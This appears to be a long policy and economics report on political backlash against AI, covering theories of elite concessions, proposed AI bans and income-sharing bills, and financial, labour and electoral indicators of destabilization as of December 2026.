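Adrian Wooldridge, a columnist at Bloomberg, expects AI to cause rebellions on a scale never seen before. He argues that economic revolutions cause resentment by disrupting people's lives, making a few people extremely rich and leaving everyone else feeling powerless. He thinks AI does all of this faster. Electricity took about four decades after Edison's first public demonstration to become common in America, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within months.

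The comparison exaggerates the difference in speed, since signing up for a website is much easier than wiring a house. Companies also take years to reorganize their work around a new technology, and that is when most jobs are likely to change. Wooldridge's history is also selective, presenting the American Populists as an example of violent revolt when they mostly organized farmers to vote. His strongest point is about powerlessness, which would help explain why people who still have good jobs are angry.

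Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that resistance tends to fail when a technology hurts a small group and offers cheaper goods to a much larger one. In the 1470s, for example, a Venetian monk who copied books by hand asked the city's ruler to act against the printing press, and the ruler ignored him. At most a few thousand Luddites were active when British textile makers employed up to a million people. By the same logic, AI that replaces junior lawyers will upset law students but please anyone who needs a cheaper contract.

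The argument has an important weakness that Transformer partly concedes. Doctors, lawyers and journalists have far more political influence than framework knitters did, and AI could threaten them all at once. The harm from data centres is also distributed differently. It falls on one town while most of the benefits go elsewhere, so the losers can easily be the majority in a local vote. Unlike the Luddites, who could not vote, residents of Ohio can put a ban on the ballot.

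Voters have stopped large technical projects before. Austrians narrowly rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, so the country's only nuclear power station, which was already built, never opened. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. But these votes had limited effect, because neighbouring countries kept building reactors and sold electricity across the border. Similarly, a company that cannot build a data centre in one Ohio town can try another town, state or country, and people in the first town can still use its AI.

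Opponents are unlikely to stop AI through local bans, though they can make it slower and more expensive to build. They may also win better terms, such as a requirement that data centre operators pay for their own power lines, which would be a partial success even if AI spreads.

### Extremism, populism or ordinary opposition

The reaction to AI does not count as extremist politics under the rules applied to the earlier surges. A town that votes to ban data centres is not rejecting the constitutional order. The alleged White House plot would qualify as extremism, but a handful of suspects falls far short of the threshold of a tenth of the national vote. No party opposed to AI had entered a national government by December 2026.

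Some of the rhetoric is populist. Sanders and Bannon both say that a rich and powerful elite has wronged ordinary people. Bannon supported Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, but on AI he wants legislation. Most people who oppose data centres simply want to keep an unwelcome building out of their town.

The timing of the protests fits the version of Perez's argument in which anger builds during the boom, but supports it only weakly, because the protests are about data centre construction, which happens during a boom by definition. If the boom ended, companies would build fewer data centres, and that source of anger might fade while unemployment gave people a new one.

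AI could also help extremists who never mention it. Trump hardly talked about robots in 2016, yet he gained votes in the places where companies had installed the most. If many people lose their jobs or social standing because of AI, a party that blames immigrants could benefit in the same way, so it is not very reassuring that radical-right parties are currently enthusiastic about AI.

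## Why settlements were reached and whether AI changes the bargain

Anger about a technology does not by itself bring a settlement. Courts sentenced Swing rioters to death, while the strikers at Flint won recognition for their union. Scholars give four main reasons why elites make concessions, and most of these reasons weaken once employers and governments no longer need people.

### Fear of revolt

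In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why nineteenth-century elites who feared a revolt gave the poor the vote instead of paying them to stay quiet. The elites knew that new voters would tax the rich.

In their model, the poor are a majority without votes. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy, and the poor divide what survives:

income per poor person after a revolt = μ × total income ÷ number of poor people

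Here μ is the share of the economy that survives a revolt. If 80% of people are poor and half the economy survives, each poor person ends up with 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63%, of the old average income. The poor gain from a revolt if they earn less than that now.

In most years the poor are too disorganized to gain anything from a revolt, so μ is zero. Occasionally a slump or a lost war gives them a chance. The elite must either pay the poor and keep power or extend the vote, and the poor then decide whether to revolt.

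Payments to the poor often fail to prevent a revolt because the elite will stop paying when the danger passes. Suppose the elite pays £10 a head in a dangerous year and nothing in a safe one, while a revolt would be worth £5 a head every year. If this year is dangerous and one year in ten is dangerous after that, each poor person can expect about £19 over ten years, made up of £10 now and an average of £1 a year for the next nine. A revolt would bring them £50. The vote would bring them £100, because a poor majority would tax the rich every year. The elite therefore has to extend the vote to prevent a revolt.

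If nine years in ten are dangerous, the payments add up to about £91 and the poor accept them. A well-organized working class may therefore get welfare without gaining political power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance decades before it became a full democracy in 1919.

Acemoglu and Robinson draw their evidence from the history of four countries. Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The Second Reform Act of 1867 came shortly after riots in Hyde Park and an economic slump. Swedish conservatives accepted reform in November 1918, amid protests at home and revolution in Germany and Russia. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that British parties extended the vote to win elections, since the Conservatives passed the 1867 act and lost the next election. But they admit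 that a party can hope to win and still lose. Members of Parliament in 1831 also seem to have responded more to petitions than to riots.

The vote is less permanent than this model assumes. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) presents a later version in which the elite can take power back by a coup.

 That is likeliest in very unequal societies, where democracy costs the rich most.

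### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

Governments have also made concessions when they needed large armies. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mass mobilization led to demands for higher taxes on the rich, to make the burden of war fairer when poor families' sons were being conscripted.

Juliana Londoño Vélez also found that top income tax rates in rich countries rose substantially in wars in which more than 2% of the population served, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She credits war rather than democracy for the increases. Dorr and Shin (2020), who studied up to 18 countries in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

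Inequality alone seems to have had little effect. Scheve and Stasavage found little evidence that countries respond to rising wealth inequality by taxing the rich more, according to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their later book. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich* describes how supporters of high taxes lost ground as memories of the world wars faded.

These findings seem to conflict with the work of Acemoglu and Robinson, who attribute the growth of redistribution to the extension of the vote. They point out that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but that period includes the First World War as well as several extensions of the vote. Their figures on schools are better evidence, because the share of British ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, long before mass conscription. Perhaps the vote was enough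 to win schools and pensions, which a government can fund by taxing almost everyone, but very high taxes on the rich required a war.

### Strikes and customers

Workers can also refuse to work. Refusing gives them the most power when employers cannot replace them, as at Flint, and the least when a machine can do their work, as on the farms where the Swing riots broke out.

Perez's explanation relies more on self-interest. She argues that business gains from a settlement because mass production needs customers with money. But no company can get this benefit by itself. If a car maker pays its workers an extra $1 million and they spend 5% of it on its cars, it recovers only $50,000 in sales. It needs other employers to raise pay too, which usually takes a strong union or a law. Many American employers fought the New Deal, so wider demand better explains why business came to accept the settlement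 than how the settlement began.

| Reason for concessions | When labour is scarce | When labour is plentiful | If AI replaces most labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolt | Workers can bargain, so they have less need to revolt | More people have little to lose | Many people have a motive, but machines may help the state stop them |
| Mass war | The state must persuade people to serve | The state can recruit cheaply | The state needs few soldiers |
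| Strikes and votes | Strikes are costly to employers | Employers can replace strikers, but votes still count | Only votes are left |
| Wider demand | Wages rise without a settlement | Business gains most from a settlement | Companies that sell to households still gain, others may not |

Plentiful labour weakens strikers, but it also leaves households with less money to spend. The loss of customer demand gives businesses more reason to want a settlement.

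### States that no longer need their citizens

AI that could do most jobs would make labour plentiful in a way no earlier technology has. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies would then stop investing in people. States build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and companies offer good pay because they need staff. If their revenue came from AI instead, neither would gain much from that spending.

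They draw a comparison with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

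Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. That supports the fear-of-revolt account, but Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would remain a credible threat once governments had advanced AI. A government could use AI to spot opponents early and autonomous drones to defeat them. It could also withdraw welfare once the danger had passed, which is the problem of broken promises that Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

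Their model assumes that a revolt always succeeds, so it cannot show how machine police would change a revolt's chances. It does suggest that rebels might gain more from a revolt in an economy that ran on machines, because a data centre is easier to seize than an engineer's skills. The larger gain would matter only if the rebels could win.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone seizes power. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and so would households' influence over what companies produce. Governments would depend less on citizens' taxes and on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Each step in replacing people could look sensible at the time, because a company or country that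 kept people in charge might lose to one that did not.

Drago and Laine's argument is a partial answer to Perez's point about customers. They expect companies and states to trade energy, land and computing power with one another, so much of the economy could eventually do without ordinary consumers. That seems a long way off. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, by their figures, and most large companies still sell to the public directly or indirectly.

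*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. People react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank failure cause it by rushing to withdraw their savings. American towns have already voted against data centres, before AI has replaced most of their residents' work. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, though opposition can fail, or turn against immigrants instead of the owners of AI.

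### Votes, professionals and a larger economy

A more direct reply is that votes do not depend on jobs. Retired people pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Research on oil discoveries gives this reply some support. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway now has a public oil fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

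Still, Norway's government needed Norwegians to run its ministries and staff its army. Votes also do not guarantee a fair division of income. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not always reduce inequality, partly because it changes the structure of the economy as well as taxes.

Professionals threatened by AI can also use their political influence to protect themselves. Doctors and lawyers, for example, can demand rules requiring a licensed person to approve an AI system's work. Hollywood writers won limits on AI in 2023, when studios still needed them. But such rules can protect one profession while raising prices for everyone else. The influence may not last if AI takes away the income and expertise that support it.

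A larger economy would make it cheaper to compensate workers. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers still earn 60 in total, but owners' income rises from 40 to 140. A tax of about 14% on owners' income would raise 20, enough to increase workers' income by a third.

Collecting the tax is difficult. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, owners can move their assets into an untaxed activity that pays less. If taxed business earns 10% and untaxed business earns 7%, any tax above 30% of income drives owners out of taxed business. AI companies cannot easily move a data centre, but they may be able to move profits abroad. Rulers may also refuse to pay compensation even when it is cheap, as in Equatorial Guinea.

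These replies are convincing for the next few years but less so for a world where AI has already replaced most workers. If workers are about to lose bargaining power, a promise of future income support is worth little to them, for the same reason that a frightened elite's promises were worth little to the poor. Workers would do better to demand something now that is hard to take back, such as shares in AI companies.

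### Plans to slow AI

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might cover some existing models. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill had not become law by early December, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

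Company leaders want milder measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only when safeguards are adequate.

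Governments have mostly offered principles for AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump gave no details.

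Some limits are already law. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans certain uses and requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks those models pose, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety plans. None of these laws or proposals changes how the income from AI is divided, so they resemble rules on boiler safety more than the Wagner Act. A long pause could still help workers indirectly by keeping their labour valuable while they bargain, though a 90-day wait would do little for them.

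### Plans to share the income

The most ambitious American plan is Sanders's bill for a public AI fund, introduced in June 2026. AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the public half of each company, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund could not sell the shares, but each year it could spend 5% of their average market value on dividends to the public and on services such as housing and health care.

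Sanders estimated that the first dividend would be about $1,000 a person, or $340 billion a year for roughly 340 million Americans. At a 5% annual payout, the fund would need shares worth $6.8 trillion, and the companies would have to be worth twice that. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), and half of it would support a dividend of only about $60 a person. The money is also supposed to come from the companies' own dividends, but many of them make no profit. A congressional report warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges (IANS, 2026, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*).

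Other plans rely on ordinary taxes. Three House Democrats proposed a tax on large AI companies of either 2% of the value of the tokens (small units of text or other data) their models process or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would pay for jobs in building and care work, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). At 3%, OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year would yield $1.5 billion, or less than $5 per American. But because the rates would rise with unemployment, the tax would raise more when people needed it, without a new vote in Congress.

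Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' excess profits. It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's wage for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). This increase would help someone between jobs much more than someone whose occupation had disappeared.

Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's fund had a co-sponsor in late September, and no federal law to share AI income seems to have passed by early December. A lack of public support is not the main obstacle, since nearly seven in ten Americans wanted AI companies to share their wealth (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*). James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, made an "AI dividend" the centre of his economic platform and told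 a crowd that "we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*).

Even some of the people who would pay are open to the idea. Amodei has written that long-term income support may become necessary, perhaps funded by taxes on AI companies, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. OpenAI has also reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Trump said in June that the public could become "a partner" in AI companies, though he had no legal mechanism for it.

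Shares would be harder to take back than a promise of benefits, but a government that owned half of the AI industry would lose money whenever it restricted the industry. It would start to resemble the rentier states that Drago and Laine describe. Sanders hopes to avoid this by using the public's voting shares to block harmful projects. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members, subject to Senate approval, so this protection would depend on whom voters elected.

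## Indicators of destabilization and how they read in December 2026

Comparisons between towns, districts and countries offer better warning signs of AI destabilizing politics than the dates of past surges, which cannot show when it might start. In those comparisons, votes shifted when banks failed, when families' debts suddenly grew and when local jobs disappeared, especially if a party offered help or someone to blame to those who lost out.

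The financial indicators have a long track record of both correct warnings and false alarms. Most of the others are too new to have a track record, so their danger levels are judgement calls.

### Lending and share prices together

Fast credit growth is the best-known warning sign of a banking crisis, but it is a weak one. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found in 2012 that a one-standard-deviation increase in a year's credit growth raises the chance of a crisis over the next five years by only 2.8 percentage points. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues got almost the same figure in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), using data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016.

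They found a much stronger signal by combining debt with prices. The signal appears when, over the same three years, business debt rises by more than nine percentage points of GDP and share prices rise by more than about 30% after inflation. A crisis began within three years in 45% of such cases, compared with about 7% in normal times. A similar signal based on household debt and house prices was followed by a crisis 37% of the time.

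So more than half of the alarms were false, in that no crisis followed within three years. The two signals also missed about a third of all crises. Raising the thresholds would reduce the false alarms but miss more crises. The signals leave time to act, since only 13% of the business alarms were followed by a crisis within a year. The American household signal was on from 2002 to 2006, and the crisis came in 2007.

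In late 2026 the United States met only one of the two conditions for the business signal. On 4 December the S&P 500 was about 60% higher than three years earlier, or roughly 45% higher after inflation, but business debt was still slowly falling relative to GDP, according to the Federal Reserve report that 樊 summarized. In past cases where shares had boomed while business debt was flat or falling, a crisis followed within three years 9 to 12% of the time. The household signal was off because household debt was also falling relative to GDP and house prices were growing slowly.

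The business reading depends heavily on what counts as debt. In an economy of about $32 trillion, nine points of GDP is nearly $2.9 trillion. Companies had about $1.1 trillion of publicly traded AI debt outstanding in October, well short of that even if they had borrowed it all in the past three years. But the seven big technology companies also have more than $3 trillion in unrecorded commitments, nearly four times the roughly $800 billion they record as debt, according to EconoTimes. If those commitments counted as debt and most were less than three years old, they could be enough to trigger the signal.

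That would overstate the danger, because the $3 trillion is a maximum. But the historical data come from a time when companies borrowed mostly through loans or bonds, so a signal built on those data could stay off while a different kind of obligation grew.

One faster measure is how much more interest companies pay to borrow than the government does. In November this gap was still below its long-run median, and it had risen only slightly for the riskiest companies. That is only partly reassuring, because lenders were also relaxed before many past crises. A sudden rise from a low level would be worrying, especially if investors also rushed to leave the funds that lend to private companies. Some of these funds were already limiting withdrawals.

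The other measure is the price of bank shares. Greenwood and colleagues use a list of crises that includes 112 episodes in which a country's bank shares fell by more than 30%. Only 41 of them involved widespread bank failures, but widespread failures rarely happened without such a fall.

### Chip shares, worked through

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested whether a steep rise in an industry's share prices predicts a crash. They were answering Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. They looked for American industries whose shares had returned at least 100% over two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years, and returned at least 50% over five years. They defined a crash as a 40% fall from any later high within two years.

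"Bubbles for Fama" found 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012 in which a US industry's stocks at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of these, 21 (53%) crashed, meaning they fell by at least 40% within the next two years. The crash rate was 20% among industries that had beaten the market by 50 points and 80% among those that had beaten it by 150. In other countries, about half of 107 run-ups ended in a crash.

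Some of the false alarms were excellent investments. Software shares, for example, met the test in August 1978 and rose another 128% in two years. Four of the 40 cases belonged to the dot-com bubble, so the effective sample is smaller than 40. Fama was right that buying after a run-up did not earn unusually low returns on average, because the winners made up for the crashes.

Chipmakers met all three conditions by December 2025, according to a note from the investment research firm Ned Davis Research, reported by ThinkAdvisor (2025). That meant roughly even odds of a crash within two years. The table tracks the PHLX Semiconductor index, which covers 30 chip companies. The figures come from Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) and *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026), and from EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9%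 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

| Date | Index at close | Below the June record |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,083 | – |
| 22 June 2026 | 14,635 | Record |
| 30 September | 12,629 | 13.7% |
| 30 October | 10,689 | 27.0% |
| 20 November | 8,409 | 42.5% |
| 30 November | 9,439 | 35.5% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | 36.0% |

A 40% fall from the index's record of 14,635 puts the crash threshold at 8,781. The index closed below that on 20 November, so chip shares crashed if daily prices count. But the study used monthly returns, and the index ended November above the threshold. From its level on 4 December, it would have to fall another 6.2% to reach the threshold, slightly less than it fell that day.

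The run-up resembles those that ended in crashes. In those earlier run-ups, prices peaked on average six months after first meeting the test, and this time the record came about six months after the Ned Davis note. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the shares lost at least 20% in a single month, and the chip index lost 20.6% in July. Companies also tend to sell many new shares before a crash. By late May, Goldman Sachs expected American companies to raise a record $225 billion from first-time share sales in 2026, largely because of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI (Fortune (2026)).

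Even a confirmed crash would be weak evidence of political destabilization. At 8,781 the index would still be 24% above its level at the start of the year, and most of the people who lost money would have bought their shares recently. The study's 40% threshold for a crash is also much smaller than the losses that followed the railway, Wall Street and dot-com booms. A crash in chip shares would become politically dangerous if it stopped AI companies from borrowing and they then defaulted.

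### Young workers in three countries

AI can also take away work without a crash, and three studies published in 2026 reach different conclusions about whether this has begun. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI.

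The American and French results may be closer than they seem, because hiring changes before headcount does. Suppose a quarter of a company's junior staff leave each year and the company normally replaces them all. If it cuts hiring by 20%, it has only 5% fewer juniors after one year, and the full 20% reduction takes many years to appear. French employers may be at an earlier stage of the same change.

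The Canadian result is harder to dismiss. Employers hire fewer beginners whenever business is slow or interest rates rise, and technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. If hiring falls just as fast in jobs that AI cannot do, AI is probably not the main cause. A fall in youth employment is therefore a poor indicator by itself, and the gap between jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that are not is a better one.

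A clearer danger sign would be falling employment among workers over 30 in the same exposed jobs while other jobs were growing. These workers have mortgages and a position to lose, and they vote more than 22-year-olds. The American paper's title is a fair summary of the situation in 2026, since job losses had not spread widely.

### Hiring, layoffs and where the losses fall

Layoffs attract more attention than missing vacancies but have made up less of AI's effect on jobs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it was the reason.

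The gap in hiring is much larger. The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The researchers attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, and they name AI only as a possible cause. The trend is also an uncertain baseline, because white-collar hiring might have slowed without AI.

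A shift from reduced hiring to mass layoffs would be more politically dangerous than the same number of job losses spread over several years. When a plant closes, hundreds of people lose their jobs on the same day and know whom to blame, whereas a graduate who gets no reply to 200 applications has no former colleagues to organize with. A reasonable alarm level is a 25% rise in total monthly layoffs over a year, about half the increase the United States saw in the 2008 crisis.

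Job losses also matter more when they are concentrated. The studies of robot adoption in the United States imply a swing of roughly two points to Trump for every 1% of an area's jobs lost. By that rough measure, an AI-related loss of 1% of local jobs would be worth watching, and a loss of 5% could change which party wins most districts. No regularly published data track AI-related job losses by area. Researchers could estimate them from county employment records, but those are published about five months after each quarter ends.

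### Labour's share of income

American employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026. The full year was likely to be the first below 50% since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This measure leaves out the self-employed, so it is lower than the roughly 60% that economists often give for labour's share.

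The record low does not prove that AI is replacing workers. The share was about 58% in 1970 and has since fallen by an average of 0.15 points a year, through periods of both political calm and anger. It also tends to fall in booms, when profits grow faster than pay. Because the share has often fallen for other reasons and in calm times, its level is a weak indicator, and the speed of its fall is more informative.

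A fall of one percentage point a year in labour's share of national income would be several times faster than the long-run average. One point is about $320 billion, or $2,000 for each of roughly 160 million workers. Many workers might not notice the loss if real pay were still rising, but they would notice if labour's share and real pay fell together, which is what English workers complained of in the early nineteenth century.

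### Votes, parties and violence

The most direct political indicator is the vote share of parties that reject the constitutional order. The danger level is 10% of the national vote, as for the earlier surges. A typical financial crisis could lift a party to that level from 8% but not from 2%. Many parties were already well above it for reasons unrelated to AI. The nationalist Alternative for Germany, part of which clearly meets the test for extremism, doubled its vote share to 20.8% in February 2025. Starting from such a high level makes AI's effect harder to measure, but also means a modest increase in support could have large consequences.

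New parties show up in the fragmentation of a parliament, which political scientists measure by the effective number of parties:

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one party's share of the seats. Two equal parties give a score of 2, while shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give 3.3. Parliaments gained about one party after post-war financial crises, so a rise of one within five years is a reasonable alarm level. But the score can miss important shifts in party support. In Germany it fell from about 4.8 after the 2021 election to 4.3 after the 2025 election because a smaller party lost all its seats, even though the Alternative for Germany doubled its vote. In the United States the score hardly changes because two parties hold almost every seat, and discontent appears within them.

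By late 2026, there had been about half a dozen serious incidents of political violence linked to AI or data centres. A number this small can double by chance, so twelve incidents in 2027 would be less alarming than two attacks by the same organized group, or a single attack that led a government to use troops or emergency powers.

Perhaps the most useful indicator is whether a major party champions people who lose work to AI, as Jobbik did for Hungarians with foreign-currency loans. By late 2026 no large party had made AI its main issue, and radical-right parties still mostly welcomed it. The danger sign would be an extremist party that turned against AI and offered those workers something specific. If a mainstream party responded first, as the Swedish Social Democrats did in the 1930s, the same grievance might lead to reform.

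### Turchin's political stress index

Peter Turchin, a scientist who builds mathematical models of history, combines several of these pressures into one number. The sociologist Jack Goldstone had devised an early version to explain the English Civil War. In *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013), Turchin multiplies three parts together:

political stress = mass pressure × elite pressure × fiscal pressure

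Each part is also a product:

- mass pressure = (GDP per person ÷ typical wage) × share of people living in cities × share of people in their twenties
- elite pressure = (GDP per person ÷ average elite income) × (number of elites ÷ number of government posts)
- fiscal pressure = (government debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

The first part is based on the idea that young people in cities rebel more easily when wages lag behind the economy. The second covers what Turchin calls elite overproduction, when more people have the wealth or education to expect power than there are positions for them. Some of those who miss out then lead the angry majority. The third covers a government too indebted and unpopular to respond.

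AI could raise the index in at least two ways. If it increased GDP per person by 20% and the typical wage by only 5%, mass pressure would rise by about 14% (1.20 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.14). If it also replaced junior lawyers and analysts, more graduates would compete for fewer good positions. Because the index is the product of its parts, a 20% increase in each of three parts would raise it by 73%.

Turchin can point to one successful forecast. He wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that the next decade was likely to be more unstable in the United States and western Europe. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev found that riots and anti-government demonstrations had increased in the United States. But unrest either rises or falls in any decade, so a forecast that it will rise has a fair chance of being right by luck.

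His evidence of regular cycles has the same weakness as the evidence for long waves. He counted American riots, lynchings and other political violence since 1780 and found peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, about 50 years apart. Three peaks are few, and there was none around 1820, when the pattern would put one. Many historians also object to the whole project. Robert Darnton wrote in 1999 that most historians had stopped believing in general laws of history.

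The index is also hard to measure. American pollsters first asked their standard question about trust in government in 1958, so Turchin needs substitutes for earlier periods. In *Ages of Discord* (2016), he uses the cost of studying at Yale relative to a worker's wage as a sign of competition within the elite. Another researcher could choose a different substitute and get a different curve. The theory also doesn't explain why the parts should be multiplied instead of added, or what level of the index means danger.

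A rough update of the fiscal part of the index shows that it reveals little about AI's effects. Federal debt was about 58% of GDP in 1958 and is now about 120%. About a quarter of Americans distrusted the government then, and about four-fifths do now. Fiscal pressure has therefore risen roughly sixfold, but nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT. The index may help explain why American politics was fragile when AI arrived, but observers cannot use it to predict when a crisis will come or to measure how much AI has added to the pressure.

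### Laws and payments

Passing a law is a weak sign of a settlement, because many laws, like the Wagner Act, achieve little until someone enforces them. Better early signs are permanent funding, inspectors with the power to punish, and support from parties that might win the next election. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on sharing income from AI.

Unemployment benefit payments show whether help reaches the people who need it. In recent years fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have received benefits, which typically replace about 40% of a worker's previous pay, so benefits replace only about an eighth of the wages that unemployed people have lost. Graduates who have never had a job get nothing. If wage losses from AI grew and benefits still replaced the same fraction, the people affected would bear nearly all of the cost.

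### A fast technology and slow statistics

Most of the best indicators were designed for economies that change slowly. Suppose the number of people losing work to AI doubles every nine months. The true number is then larger than the published one by a factor of

2^(age of the figures in months ÷ 9)

Figures that are one month old are too low by 8%, which hardly matters, but the true number is 2.5 times the published one after a year and 16 times after three years. Academic studies often use data at least a year old. A signal based on three years of debt growth is designed to react slowly, and elections react even more slowly.

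Figures that are published sooner are noisier. The official count showed a loss of 6,000 US jobs in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Revelio Labs, a company that estimates employment from online data, estimated a gain of 37,600. The two figures are compatible because the official monthly figure has a margin of error of more than 100,000.

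Share prices, including those of banks, and company bond yields are available daily. The United States publishes unemployment benefit claims weekly and figures on jobs, hiring and layoffs monthly. Labour's share of income and most company accounts come out quarterly and can be late. Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for its quarterly filing, according to Ehsan. OpenAI does not have to publish accounts, so investors learned from a newspaper that its revenue had barely grown in two months.

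Governments could close some of these gaps cheaply by asking employers each month how many beginners they hired in each occupation, and by requiring AI companies to report their lease commitments and revenue every quarter.

### Readings and combinations

Watching more indicators makes a false alarm more likely. If each of ten independent indicators has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The chance that two particular indicators both give false alarms is only 1%. Real indicators are related, so the chance of a joint false alarm would be higher than 1%, but a combination is still much better evidence than any single reading.

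| Indicator | Danger level | Latest reading | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business debt and share prices over three years | Debt up nine points of GDP, real share prices up 30% | Debt falling, share prices up about 45% | Half on |
| Household debt and house prices over three years | Debt up 7.6 points of GDP, real house prices up about 14% | Debt falling, slow price growth | Off |
| Chip shares | 40% below peak | 36% below on 4 December, 42.5% on 20 November | Borderline |
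| Interest on risky company debt | Sudden rise from a low level | Slightly up, still low | Off |
| Employment in exposed jobs | Falling among workers over 30 while other jobs grow | Gap of 19% for young Americans, no clear effect on headcount in France or on hiring in Canada | Early sign |
| Total layoffs | Up a quarter in a year | About 5,000 a month blamed on AI | Off |
| Local job losses from AI | 1% of an area's jobs | No regular figures | Unknown |
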